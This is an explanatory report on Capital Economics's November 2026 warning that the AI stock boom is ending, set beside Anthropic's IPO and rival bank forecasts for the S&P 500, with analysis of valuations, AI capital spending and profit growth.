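# Capital Economics's claim that the AI stock boom is in its final stages, and Anthropic's stock market listing

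## What Capital Economics said, and what Fortune added

On Monday 16 November 2026 the research firm Capital Economics told its clients that the artificial intelligence (AI) stock boom was "in its final stages". This boom is the rise in the share prices of companies that investors expect to profit from AI, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the large cloud-computing companies. Shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, were due to begin trading three days later, after its initial public offering (IPO), the sale in which a company first offers its shares to the public.

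*The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, reported two reasons given by Joe Maher, a markets economist at the firm. He said that companies' sales of new shares were falling, and he saw "investors' waning appetite for new shares of AI-firms at lofty valuations", meaning share prices that are high relative to profits. Maher called Anthropic's listing, which offered up to about $64 billion of shares, "a key test". Investors bought the shares, which closed 17% higher on their first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026).

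Maher's first reason, a fall in share issuance, seems to conflict with the firm's earlier warning. Capital Economics' *What share issuance can tell us about the AI bubble* treated high and rising gross issuance as the warning sign. (Gross issuance counts all the new shares that companies sell in a period; net issuance subtracts the shares they buy back or retire.) The two views are consistent if the danger is that companies sell a flood of new shares and investors then lose their appetite for them. Maher may well have meant that, but the phrases Lichtenberg quoted from him don't settle it. They also don't include a figure for the fall in issuance or a date for the end of the boom.

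The note is for subscribers, so the public knows it mainly through press reports. Capital Economics studies economies and the markets that depend on them, and normally sells its research. On the page for its podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, the firm describes itself as "a world-leading provider of macroeconomic insight". Clients subscribe to its notes, forecasts, data and charting tools. Newcomers can use free credits to open single notes or try the service free for two weeks, an offer the firm advertises beside its share forecasts. Much of its research now concerns AI. In three weeks of July 2026, it published notes on subjects including Chinese AI models, Mexico's exports of AI-related products, Australian data centres and the effect of AI on Japanese inflation.

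Capital Economics earns its money from subscriptions, so it does not need Anthropic's shares to sell. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose forecasts also appear in the Fortune article, do have an interest in the sale. Lichtenberg pointed out that they are the first two of the 22 underwriters (the banks that arrange a share sale) on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. That interest is relevant when reading the banks' forecasts, but it is hardly a reason to believe Capital Economics over them, because a research firm also has a commercial interest in making predictions that clients remember.

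### How near "final" is

The phrase "in its final stages" could mean weeks or years, but Capital Economics is more specific on its public page about shares. There it describes the AI boom as "increasingly on borrowed time" and expects a downturn "over the next year or so". It also says that markets full of technology companies, such as those of the United States, Korea and Taiwan, may keep doing better than others for a few more months, so it is not advising clients to expect a crash before Christmas. The firm attributes the recent trouble in share markets more to rising yields on government bonds than to any new doubt about technology firms. When safe bonds pay more, investors have less reason to pay high prices for shares.

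Capital Economics had made the claim before November. On 25 June 2026 the firm wrote that the AI rally "may be approaching its final stages" and described an "equity bubble close to bursting", as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. A bubble here means a rise that has carried prices well beyond what profits can support. By September the firm had dropped the "may". John Higgins, its chief economic adviser for financial markets, saw "plenty of signs" that an AI bubble had reached its "late stages", and the firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. Maher's sentence of 16 November is firmer than the one from June, but it adds little to what Higgins had already said beyond presenting the Anthropic listing as a public test of investors' appetite.

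Capital Economics took the opposite view in an earlier note, arguing that the AI stock boom had not run its course and that the US stock market would "charge ahead".

Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reported on 8 November that Capital Economics expected the S&P 500 to be 12% lower by the end of 2027, which would leave it 17% below its early October peak. The index had therefore already fallen about 6% from that peak by the time of the forecast. The S&P 500 tracks the share prices of about 500 large US companies, weighted by market value, so a handful of very large technology companies can move the whole index.

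Market commentators usually call a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak a correction. CBS News reported in September that the firm was forecasting a correction in 2027, but CBS defined a correction as a fall of at least 20%. A 17% fall would meet only the usual definition. The two forecasts need not conflict, because the index could fall by 20% or more during 2027 and recover some of the loss by December.

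### Who said what in the Fortune article

Lichtenberg set Maher's claim beside the work of several other economists, and a hurried reader could easily credit all of it to Capital Economics.

The gloomiest forecasts came from David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the arm of JPMorgan Chase that manages investors' money. Kelly expects US growth to slow to 1.6% over the next four quarters, with hiring stuck near 50,000 jobs a month. The article's summary line shortens the source to "JPMorgan", which wrongly suggests that the bank's own economists made the forecast. The hiring figure is the net change, jobs gained minus jobs lost, in payrolls, the US government's monthly count of jobs at employers, excluding farms. Payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month in the year to September, then by 165,000 in October.

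"Jobless growth" is a phrase from economists at Goldman Sachs for an economy whose output rises while employers add few workers. Goldman also estimated that AI spending accounted for more than half of the growth in US business investment in the first three quarters of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimated that breakeven hiring, the monthly gain in jobs that keeps the unemployment rate steady, is also about 50,000, which makes the hiring numbers look less alarming. Both banks expect clearly faster growth than Kelly does.

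The argument connecting these pieces is Fortune's own. Lichtenberg reasoned that AI had been driving the growth in "jobless growth", and that hiring was weak even so. "Take the boom away and you could be left with the jobless part," the article reads. The "could" is a fair hedge, but the argument blurs two meanings of "boom". Maher's claim concerned share prices, whereas Goldman's estimate, which supports the idea that AI drives growth, concerns spending on equipment and buildings. Lichtenberg's opening sentence refers to "the AI stock boom", but the headline has only "the AI boom", and much of the argument depends on treating the two as the same. Share prices could fall for a year while companies kept building data centres, and the growth would then not vanish in the way the article suggests.

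Kelly mainly blames the weak hiring on a shortage of workers after a sharp reversal in immigration policy, an explanation that does not depend on AI either. If he is right, hiring would stay low whether or not the boom lasted.

Days earlier, Capital Economics had taken a milder view of the economic damage. It said a retreat in AI investment could slow US growth but would probably not cause a recession as long as demand for AI services stayed firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Slow growth with little hiring would still fit Lichtenberg's picture, but the warning about jobs did not come from Capital Economics, the source of the headline.

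### Two booms on two timetables

Goldman measured the AI investment boom, which is the rise in spending on chips, data centres and power for AI. This is mostly capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings rather than on wages or electricity bills. The sums are very large because the assets are physical. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI models at about $8.2 billion, with roughly two-thirds going on computing equipment and the rest on property and power supply.

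Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build and run data centres on this scale. Van Nieuwerburgh counted five: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Oracle. In 2020 their capital expenditure came to about $97 billion in all. By 2025 it had passed $400 billion, and he projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Their spending would then exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so the companies increasingly turn to leases, joint ventures and outside lenders.

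The booms in AI shares and AI spending reinforce each other. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker's revenue grows and its shares rise. High share prices in turn make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, since each new share they sell brings in more. Yet the two booms can end at different times. Share prices can drop in an afternoon if investors change their minds about profits several years away, while the owner of a half-built data centre will often finish it because contracts with suppliers are already in place. Share prices are therefore likely to fall before spending does, as Capital Economics expects.

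In a note of 6 November, Vicky Redwood, the firm's chief economic adviser, forecast that AI investment would grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028, according to Sina Finance's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the note. Combined with the firm's share forecast, this means the S&P 500 would fall in 2027 while AI spending was still rising. The same summary puts hyperscaler investment at $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion or more in 2027. If the 10% drop applied to $1 trillion, the companies would still spend about $900 billion in 2028, more than in 2026.

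Capital Economics distinguishes the boom in AI investment from the rally in AI shares. Its earlier note, *AI investment boom to power economy*, predicted a "multi-year capex boom" in a forecast about growth and interest rates. In July 2026 the firm was still describing the "AI investment boom" as a bonanza for electronics manufacturers across Asia, a month after it had begun to warn that the rally in AI shares might be nearing its end. The two views are compatible, although a headline that refers only to "the AI boom" makes them look contradictory.

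The distinction also matters for the wider economy, because a fall in AI investment and a fall in share prices would do harm in different ways. *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, considers the two separately. Lower AI investment would reduce gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. But the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports do not count towards GDP, so a matching fall in imports would offset a large part of the loss. Lower share prices would make shareholders less wealthy, and they would probably spend less, even if every planned data centre went ahead. A disorderly fall in the markets could do further damage by making everyone more cautious, though the post does not estimate how much.

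Maher's claim and the argument Fortune built on it raise three separate questions. One is whether share prices are near the end of their rise. Falling issuance, the reception of Anthropic's shares and Capital Economics's record in predicting markets all bear on this question.

Another is whether AI spending can pay for itself. Redwood calculated that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the hyperscalers' planned spending. She thought this possible, but only with a much faster and harsher upheaval than the economy has seen so far, including large-scale replacement of existing companies and workers. Someone could accept that the revenue will arrive and still think investors have paid too much for it.

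Lichtenberg feared that American growth would suffer if either boom ended. According to EconoTimes, Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects the fallout to hit the economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and Korea, more heavily.

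## The case that the boom is ending

Capital Economics made its fullest argument on 10 September 2026, two months before Anthropic's listing. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* that James Reilly, the firm's senior markets economist, compared the US stock market with past peaks on five counts and found it "consistent with a late-stage bubble". Share prices were high relative to profits and to bond yields. Analysts expected profits to grow at a rate that Reilly thought unsustainable. The hyperscalers were investing so much that their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was likely to turn negative in 2027. A few companies made up an extreme share of the market's value. Companies were also selling new shares in the quantities seen months before earlier booms ended.

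Reilly said that most of the measures were "at, or close to, levels that have preceded past stock market peaks", not that all of them had reached records. The five measures also overlap, which makes them weaker evidence than five warnings with separate causes. When investors bid up the shares of a few chipmakers, the whole market becomes more expensive and more concentrated, and the high prices encourage companies to sell more shares.

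### Prices compared with profits and bonds

Analysts usually judge a share price by dividing it by a year's earnings per share. A single year can mislead, because profits surge in booms and shrink in recessions. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) uses a ten-year average instead:

CAPE = index level ÷ average yearly earnings per share over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation

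John Higgins of Capital Economics put the S&P 500's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) above 40 in June 2026, up more than 12 points since the start of 2023, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom* (2026). CAPE divides an index's level by its companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings per share over the past decade, so an index at 4,000 with average earnings of $100 per share has a CAPE of 40. The S&P 500's record is 44.19, which it reached in December 1999 (Storm, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*).

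The market looks less extreme when analysts divide its price by the profits they expect in future.

| Measure for the S&P 500 | Around the dotcom peak | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 44 | above 40 (June) |
| Price ÷ profits expected over the next 12 months | above 24 | about 21 (June) |
| Price ÷ profits on a three-year forward view | above 22 | about 17 (June) |
| Expected profits as a percentage of price | about 4.2% | about 4.8% (June) |
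| Yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds | above 6% | 4.97% (11 September) |

The CAPE makes shares look more expensive than the 12-month ratio does because profits have grown so fast. Dividing the CAPE of 40 by the 12-month ratio of 21 shows that analysts expected the coming year's profits to be about 1.9 times the past decade's average. The same calculation for the dotcom peak gives about 1.8. Profits growing at a steady 4% a year after inflation would give only about 1.2. In both booms, the market looked cheaper on forecasts because the forecasts were unusually high. After 2000, the profits did not last.

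Whether the market is near its 1999 extreme therefore depends on how far one trusts the earnings forecasts. Higgins trusts them less than most, and gives more weight to CAPE because he doubts that the recent growth in earnings can continue. He also notes that technology investment is high relative to the size of the economy, and the market value of non-financial US companies is close to a record relative to their net worth. He estimates that the rise in CAPE accounts for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's rally since early 2023, but the rise in the three-year forward ratio accounts for only about 13%. Someone who believes the forecasts would therefore attribute nearly all of the rally to growing profits.

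Reilly also compared shares with US government bonds, called Treasuries. The earnings yield is the yearly profit per dollar of shares, or the price-earnings ratio turned upside down. At a ratio of 21, $100 of shares represents about $4.80 of yearly profit, slightly less than a ten-year Treasury paid in September. Investors accept less because they expect profits to grow. Reilly thought this comparison was near its dotcom extreme, but the simple version in the table doesn't show that. The earnings yield was roughly two percentage points below the bond yield around the 2000 peak, but only about 0.2 points below it in September 2026.

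A better comparison of shares with bonds allows for inflation, since company profits tend to rise with prices and the interest on an ordinary bond does not. The excess CAPE yield is the inverse of CAPE (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%) minus the Treasury yield after inflation. According to Sharecafe's *Capital Economics: AI Boom Not Bursting Soon*, Jonas Goltermann, also of Capital Economics, had earlier argued that the market was less stretched than in the late 1990s because inflation-protected Treasury bonds paid less than they did then. Bond yields have surged since, which weakens his argument. Reilly may well be right about the direction, but shares were more expensive relative to bonds in 2000.

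### Profits that may not last

Reilly wrote in September that expected growth in earnings per share over the next 12 months matched the peak of the dotcom bubble. In May, Goldman Sachs expected S&P 500 companies to earn $340 per share in 2026, up 24%, and $385 in 2027, up another 13% (*The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb*, 2026). The bank attributed about half of the 2026 growth to companies that benefit from building AI infrastructure.

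The index could end 2027 at about 6,500, as Reilly forecast, if profits stopped growing, without collapsing, and investors paid a somewhat lower multiple of earnings. Goldman's target of 8,000 for the end of 2026 is roughly 21 times the earnings per share of $385 it expected for the following year. If investors came to expect no growth beyond $340, the same multiple would put the index at about 7,100. If they also paid only 19 times earnings, it would be close to 6,500.

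Reilly told CBS News that the earnings growth expected of leading AI firms looked "really stretched" compared with the growth of the US economy. Fortune China (2026) reported in March that Bloomberg Intelligence expected profits to grow by about 18% at the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large US technology companies that includes Nvidia, and by 11% at the other companies in the S&P 500. In an economy growing by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, profits that grew by 18% a year would double as a share of the economy in about six years. The companies sell worldwide, so they could sustain this growth for a while, but not for decades.

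In March, Higgins had gone further and said the bubble might be in the profits themselves. A chipmaker's profits come largely from hyperscalers' spending, so if the hyperscalers cut back, a share price that looked reasonable on last year's profits turns out to have been high. During a building boom, the chipmaker records the whole sale at once while its customer spreads the cost over several years, so total reported profits rise before anyone knows whether the equipment will pay for itself. Higgins also thought a weak economy could hurt AI companies' profits even if demand for AI held up.

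This is a serious worry, but it fits poorly with the firm's other claims. The premium that investors paid for technology shares had plunged since the end of October 2025, and in March Higgins concluded that if valuation alone defined a bubble, the bubble had "already burst", according to Barron's' *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?*. In June he cited valuation as a sign that the boom was in its last phase. He did not contradict himself, because in March he was measuring the premium on technology shares and in June he was comparing the whole index with ten years of profits. Still, it is hard to prove a forecaster wrong if he finds a bubble in prices when multiples are high and in profits when multiples are low.

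### A market that depends on a few companies

The Bank of England's *All chips in!* puts AI-related companies at about 26% of the S&P 500's value in late 2022 and 44% in October 2025. The five largest companies made up 30% of the index in late 2025, which was the highest share in half a century according to Wikipedia's *AI bubble*, and so higher than in 2000. By May 2026, the ten largest made up 41% of the index's value and earned 34% of its profits, according to a news summary by AllMind.

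The S&P 500 is so concentrated that if those ten companies lost 30% of their value and all other share prices stayed the same, the index would fall by about 12%. Reilly added that rallies led by so few shares have often proved unsustainable.

Profit figures weaken the comparison with a mania, however. In May, investors were paying about 35% more for each dollar of profit at the top ten companies than at the rest of the index. That is a sizeable premium, but most of the ten companies' weight in the index reflected their actual profits. Concentration is therefore better evidence of how much damage a fall in AI shares would do than of whether a fall is coming.

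### The June swings and the last steep rise

Reilly had seen an earlier warning in chip shares. In late June 2026 SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, said it planned to slow its AI memory business. Korea's Kospi index, which SK Hynix and Samsung dominate, had set a record the week before. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Kospi quickly lost 10%, including its fifth-worst daily fall, and that share indices around the world then fell too. Capital Economics pointed out that such sell-offs had previously happened only in the bear markets, or long declines, that accompanied the Asian financial crisis, the dotcom crash and the global financial crisis. Reilly called the swings "evidence of excessive froth".

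He was also struck that news from one company could move markets everywhere. Chip shares had been "the only game in town", returning far more than even other AI shares, so he feared that nothing would hold the market up if chipmakers struggled too. Strong results from the US memory maker Micron steadied share prices briefly, before price increases by Apple and a report that OpenAI might delay its IPO set off another fall.

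The swings show how nervous investors had become, but the historical comparison doesn't help much in judging how long the boom will last. If falls like this normally happen during a bear market, then one that came days after a record has no clear precedent.

Capital Economics forecast a "blow-off phase", a last steep rise in share prices before they fall. Late in a boom, people buy shares because prices are rising, and sceptics who had bet against the market give up and join them. Prices climb faster than profits until few buyers remain, and then a small disappointment can start a rush to sell. In June the firm expected the S&P 500 to gain another 12% by the end of the year and then lose 21% in 2027.

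The S&P 500 closed at 7,722.72 on 2 October, according to Reuters' *Panmure Liberum forecasts S&P 500 falling to 5,000* (2026), only about 5% above its late-June level, and it peaked in early October. The steep rise may still come, or the boom may end without one. The idea of a blow-off also makes Capital Economics's view harder to test, since both rising and falling prices can count as signs that the end is near.

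### A mild ending, or a crash

On 6 November, Vicky Redwood forecast that shares would fall by the end of 2027 and that AI investment would drop by about 10%, but not until 2028. She expected technology-heavy indices to lose much more than the S&P 500. She had doubts about AI revenue, and she also thought higher energy prices or higher long-term borrowing costs could make the investment hard to finance.

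Ma reported that Redwood did not expect spending to collapse. Hyperscalers must replace ageing equipment, they benefit from their size, and each fears losing a market in which the winner may take most of the business. They could also spread any cuts over several years. Businesses would keep finding uses for existing data centres, and Redwood expected AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years. On this view, the technology would keep spreading after the shares fell, much as internet use kept growing after 2000.

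She forecast slower US growth in 2028 "but not a major downturn". Unfinished data centres and imported hardware would limit the slowdown. Her colleague Stephen Brown also pointed out on 9 November that technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Neil Shearing added that American factories made more of the equipment in the dotcom boom than in this one, and that heavy borrowing by banks played a larger role in the housing crisis of the 2000s, according to EconoTimes.

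Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates the world's central banks, sees the AI investment boom as a successor to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in recession. Redwood accepted that recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, but argued that a fall in capital spending alone has generally not been enough to cause one. That is fair, but she also forecast a fall in share prices and thought credit might tighten. *What if the AI boom reverses?* (2026), a column in The Star, estimates that a 5% drop in US technology investment could lower GDP by up to one percentage point, about ten times Redwood's estimate for a drop twice as large.

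Joachim Klement, an analyst at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, expects a much larger fall in shares than Capital Economics does. On 5 October he forecast that the S&P 500 would be at 5,000 by the end of 2027, more than 35% below its latest close. Capital Economics's September forecast of 6,500 was about 16% below the same close. On Goldman's estimate of 2027 earnings, the index would trade at 17 times profits at 6,500 and 13 times at 5,000. For Klement's forecast to be right, either the multiple would have to be far below its present level or profits would have to fall.

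Klement put more of the blame on borrowing costs. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had both raised interest rates in September, and he thought further rises could hasten the end of the long climb in share prices. In *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*, a Chinese report of an interview with him, he said the hyperscalers had almost exhausted their free cash flow just as debt was becoming too expensive for them (卞, 2026). In his account, lenders could force the boom to stop, whereas Redwood's has companies slowing down mostly because of disappointing returns.

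Klement seems less certain than his target suggests. In mid-September he was still forecasting 8,300 for the end of 2027, and about three weeks later he cut that target by 40%. He thinks the bubble will burst in 2027 or 2028 and admits he may be early. He was not yet telling clients to sell, but suggested they move into defensive shares, such as food, tobacco and drug companies, if the S&P 500 dropped below its average over the past 200 days. That advice relies on a fall in prices, not on his forecast, to tell clients when to act.

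### Whether these signals can date a peak

The main objection to Reilly's case, which leaves most of his figures undisputed, is that high prices and heavy concentration are poor predictors of when a fall will start, even though they may well mean poor returns over the next ten years.

Before the present boom, CAPE had been above 40 only from February 1999 to September 2000, according to Panmure Liberum. The S&P 500 peaked in March 2000, about 13 months after the ratio passed 40. CAPE passed 40 again in November 2025, so the same delay would put a peak in December 2026, but a single case is a poor basis for a forecast. Lower thresholds are even worse for timing a peak. Storm notes that the ratio has been above 30 since December 2023. Someone who sold shares at the end of that month would have missed a rise of more than 60% by October 2026.

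Higgins called the excess CAPE yield a reliable guide to long-run returns on shares relative to Treasury bonds, and said it pointed to below-average returns over the coming decade. This is a weaker claim than the word "bubble" might suggest, because a decade of poor returns can start with a strong year. An index that gains 20% in its first year and nothing over the next nine returns less than 2% a year over the decade, but anyone who sold at the start would have missed the 20% gain.

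Record prices are no better as a signal that the boom is ending. Capital Economics itself found that, since 1964, returns had been slightly stronger in the 12 months after a new high than in the 12 months after an average day, according to Investing.com's *AI enthusiasm will likely take S&P 500 above 7000 in 2026* (2025). Goldman Sachs (2025) similarly said that market concentration is a risk to investors but that past episodes did not necessarily end in crisis.

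*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in The Economist for signs of speculation. They put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dotcom crash. They also found that the press often "cries wolf". Their index estimates the probability that a bubble exists, not when it will burst. It is also not fully independent of Capital Economics, since journalists write about warnings like Reilly's.

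The firm can fairly answer that it never relied on valuation alone to predict when the boom would end. Capital Economics said in July that its markets team had been more optimistic than most about AI shares for three years, even though the shares were already expensive. In an earlier note, the firm expected valuations to become stretched enough for a correction "eventually", but not before 2027. A forecaster who treated a high CAPE as a signal to sell would have turned pessimistic much earlier.

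To judge when the boom will end, the firm has looked at how investors and companies behave. In February 2026 Higgins pointed to a shift of money into smaller companies and value shares, which have low prices relative to profits. A similar shift began about 11 months before the dotcom bubble burst, according to *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same interval would put the end of this boom in January 2027, but Higgins acknowledged that many such shifts had been false alarms.

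The investment firm GMO (2026) has its own list of signs: a collapse in the most speculative shares, strong gains in high-quality ones and a slowing market. In January it did not yet see them. Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* (2025) found high valuations plausible but heavy share issuance absent, which was one reason the asset manager rejected the label "bubble". By September 2026 Reilly was reporting an issuance boom, which made Acadian's objection much weaker. Capital Economics's case for an end in 2027 also depends heavily on issuance, because it is the only one of Reilly's five indicators that, by his account, had given months rather than years of warning.

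## The case that the boom will continue

Most large banks and brokers expect American shares to rise in 2027. Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) reports that eleven of them forecast, on average, that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,591, about 17% above its level at the end of November. Capital Economics forecasts about 6,500, roughly a quarter below that average.

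UBS Global Wealth Management and Wells Fargo both forecast 8,200, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley 8,700, and Deutsche Bank 9,000. The highest forecast, 10,000, came from Steve Chiavarone, who runs share investments at the asset manager Federated Hermes (Ma, 2026, *Stock market correction?*, 21 November). These optimists expect company profits to grow enough to lift share prices, even though they don't expect AI spending to grow at its recent pace for ever. Goldman also expects prices to swing more than in recent years.

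### Earnings and multiples

An index level is the product of two numbers:

index level = earnings per share × earnings multiple

Deutsche Bank expects S&P 500 companies to earn $430 per share in 2027, so the index would trade at about 21 times earnings if it reached 9,000. At Capital Economics's forecast of 6,500, it would trade at about 15 times the same earnings. The two forecasts seem to differ only in how much investors will pay for those earnings.

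But Capital Economics would be unlikely to accept the $430. In September, when forecasts were lower, Reilly had already called the expected growth in profits unsustainable. Deutsche Bank puts 2026 earnings at $362, and the index stood near 7,300 on 4 December, or about 20 times that figure. The index could still fall to 6,500 without a collapse in either earnings or the multiple. If the multiple stayed at 20, earnings would have to fall 11%, to about $322. If earnings stayed at $362, the multiple would have to fall to 18.

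Deutsche Bank's forecast is also less bold than it looks, because it assumes that the multiple will rise only from 20 to 21 and that nearly all of the gain will come from profit growth. The bank therefore disagrees with Capital Economics mainly about earnings. Capital Economics doubts that profits can grow so fast, and it also thinks shares are expensive even relative to the profits companies have already made.

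The banks disagree mostly about the price-to-earnings multiple. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) lists their targets and the earnings each one is based on. The last column gives the multiple, which is the target divided by those earnings.

| Forecaster | S&P 500, end of 2027 | Earnings per share, 2027 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 7,800 | $420 | 18.6 |
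| JPMorgan | 8,200 | $430 | 19.1 |
| Wells Fargo | 8,200 | $425 | 19.3 |
| Citi | 8,300 | $415 | 20.0 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8,700 | $420 | 20.7 |
| Deutsche Bank | 9,000 | $430 | 20.9 |
| Société Générale | 8,500 | $400 | 21.3 |

Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect identical profits, but their index targets are 900 points apart. Société Générale expects the lowest profits in the table but forecasts a higher index than four of the others. To reach Chiavarone's target of 10,000, the index would have to trade at about 23 times the earnings Deutsche Bank forecasts for it.

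The multiples that banks quote can mislead because they use earnings from different years. Morgan Stanley's S&P 500 target of 8,700 is 19 times the $458 it expects companies to earn in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sets 12-Month S&P 500 Target at 8,700* (2026). JPMorgan's target of 8,200 is also 19 times earnings, but for 2027.

### Profits that companies have already made

The companies leading the present boom earn large profits, whereas many internet companies of the late 1990s had none, and investors bought their shares in the hope of future profits. 财联社's *海外研选日报1201* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research, reports Deutsche Bank's calculation that the profits of S&P 500 companies grew by about 34% year over year in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

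Large growth and technology companies supplied about 20 percentage points of the third-quarter profit growth, and energy companies about six. But profits rose in all 11 sectors of the index, and the median company's earnings per share grew by about 15%. Profits grew by more than 10% even without the energy and materials sectors, technology companies and other companies that benefit from AI. This broad growth is the best evidence the optimists have, because a boom in data centres alone would not produce it.

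Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, sees the gains from AI spreading to the companies that use it. By his count, 44% of S&P 500 companies cite at least one measurable benefit from AI, up from 32% a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Morgan Stanley's Wilson Sets 8,700 S&P Target After One Last Dip*, 2026). Analysts have also been raising their profit forecasts more for those companies than for others. However, the companies report these benefits themselves, and the 44% could include companies whose only benefit is small.

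Some of the profit growth does depend on the building boom. AI investment contributes close to half of the growth in 2026 earnings per share, and Goldman Sachs expects that contribution to fade, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026). Deutsche Bank notes that chipmakers, especially makers of memory chips, have earned much of their extra profit by raising prices during a shortage. Those profits could shrink once supply catches up, even if customers keep buying as many chips. Ro adds that depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life, will increasingly weigh on earnings.

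The banks have allowed for slower profit growth. Goldman expects earnings to grow by 36% in 2026 but only 11% in 2027, which is the historical median outside recessions according to Deutsche Bank. Goldman's target therefore doesn't depend on another exceptional year, though it assumes that companies can keep the profits they gained in 2026. *Market Pulse November* (Tse, Tousley and Guenther, 2026), from Goldman's asset management arm, notes that share prices have sometimes risen for years after profit growth peaked. Higgins's worry about a bubble in profits is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the 2026 profits will last at all.

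### Multiples that have already fallen

In June investors were paying about 21 times the profits that analysts expected over the following 12 months. In early December they were paying about 17 times the profits that Deutsche Bank forecast for 2027. The optimists think this means prices already reflect much of the bad news.

Société Générale blames the falling multiple on three changes in 2026: the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds rose by about one percentage point, the dollar by 7% and oil by 50%. It expects all of them to reverse. By the measure of Deutsche Bank's equity strategists, led by Binky Chadha, investors held fewer shares after the November sell-off than they had about 87% of the time since 2010. The strategists reckon prices implied almost no growth in profits, and say such sell-offs have usually taken six to eight weeks to settle.

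The multiple fell because analysts raised their profit forecasts, though, as the S&P 500 was at almost the same level in early December as in late June. The cyclically adjusted ratio that Capital Economics prefers uses only past earnings and will have changed little. Shares therefore look much cheaper than in the summer only to investors who trust the forecasts. Ro suspects that the fall in the multiple partly reflects doubts about them.

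Lower interest rates would also support the multiple. Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief global equity strategist, expects inflation, bond yields and oil prices to moderate in 2027. Société Générale expects the US Federal Reserve to raise rates for the last time in March, and thinks investors will start paying higher multiples after that. Ma reports that some analysts expect rate cuts later in the year because they assume the Iran war will be over by then.

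Deutsche Bank has one of the highest targets but does not count on lower interest rates. EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026) reports that the bank expects three more quarter-point rate rises by March 2027 and a ten-year Treasury yield of 5.05% at the end of 2027. At 9,000, the earnings yield on shares would be slightly below the bond yield, as it was in September. Chadha's team responds that sudden swings in interest rates hurt shares more than a high but steady rate does. Wilson seems more worried about rates, and names a Federal Reserve that tightens more than investors expect as the main danger to Morgan Stanley's forecast.

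The optimists mostly saw the November fall in prices as a brief panic. Viktor Shvets, head of global desk strategy at Macquarie Capital, wrote on 20 November that "today's panic does not feel like an AI bust", though he added that a stampede can still be informative. His remark is only one experienced observer's reading of a single day's trading. On 18 November, Wilson had told investors to buy if the S&P 500 fell to between 7,100 and 7,300. The index had dropped to about 6,900 by the time Shvets wrote, and was back near 7,300 two weeks later.

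### Whether a slower build-out would help

Chiavarone argues that a modest slowdown in building data centres would be good for the boom. If the hyperscalers spent less, they would keep more of the cash from their operations and need to borrow less. Demand for scarce equipment and power would ease, which would help bring inflation down. The Federal Reserve would then have less reason to raise rates, and the companies could keep investing for longer.

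Deutsche Bank makes a similar argument. It expects the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.35 trillion in 2027, and the growth rate to peak that year. As they turn from building to selling AI services, their profits should grow faster again. Redwood, at Capital Economics, also expects spending to slow gradually. She therefore agrees with the optimists on much of what will happen to AI investment, but draws the opposite conclusion about share prices.

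One difficulty for Chiavarone's argument is that slower spending would help the cash flow of hyperscalers such as Amazon but hurt the revenue of suppliers such as Nvidia, and both companies are large parts of the S&P 500. Deutsche Bank's analysts disagree on how to invest given this. Its equity strategists recommend shares in chipmakers, while its credit team recommends holding less debt than usual from chipmakers, new cloud companies and data centres. Both could be right, since a lender gains nothing extra if a borrower's profits double but can lose most of the loan if the borrower fails.

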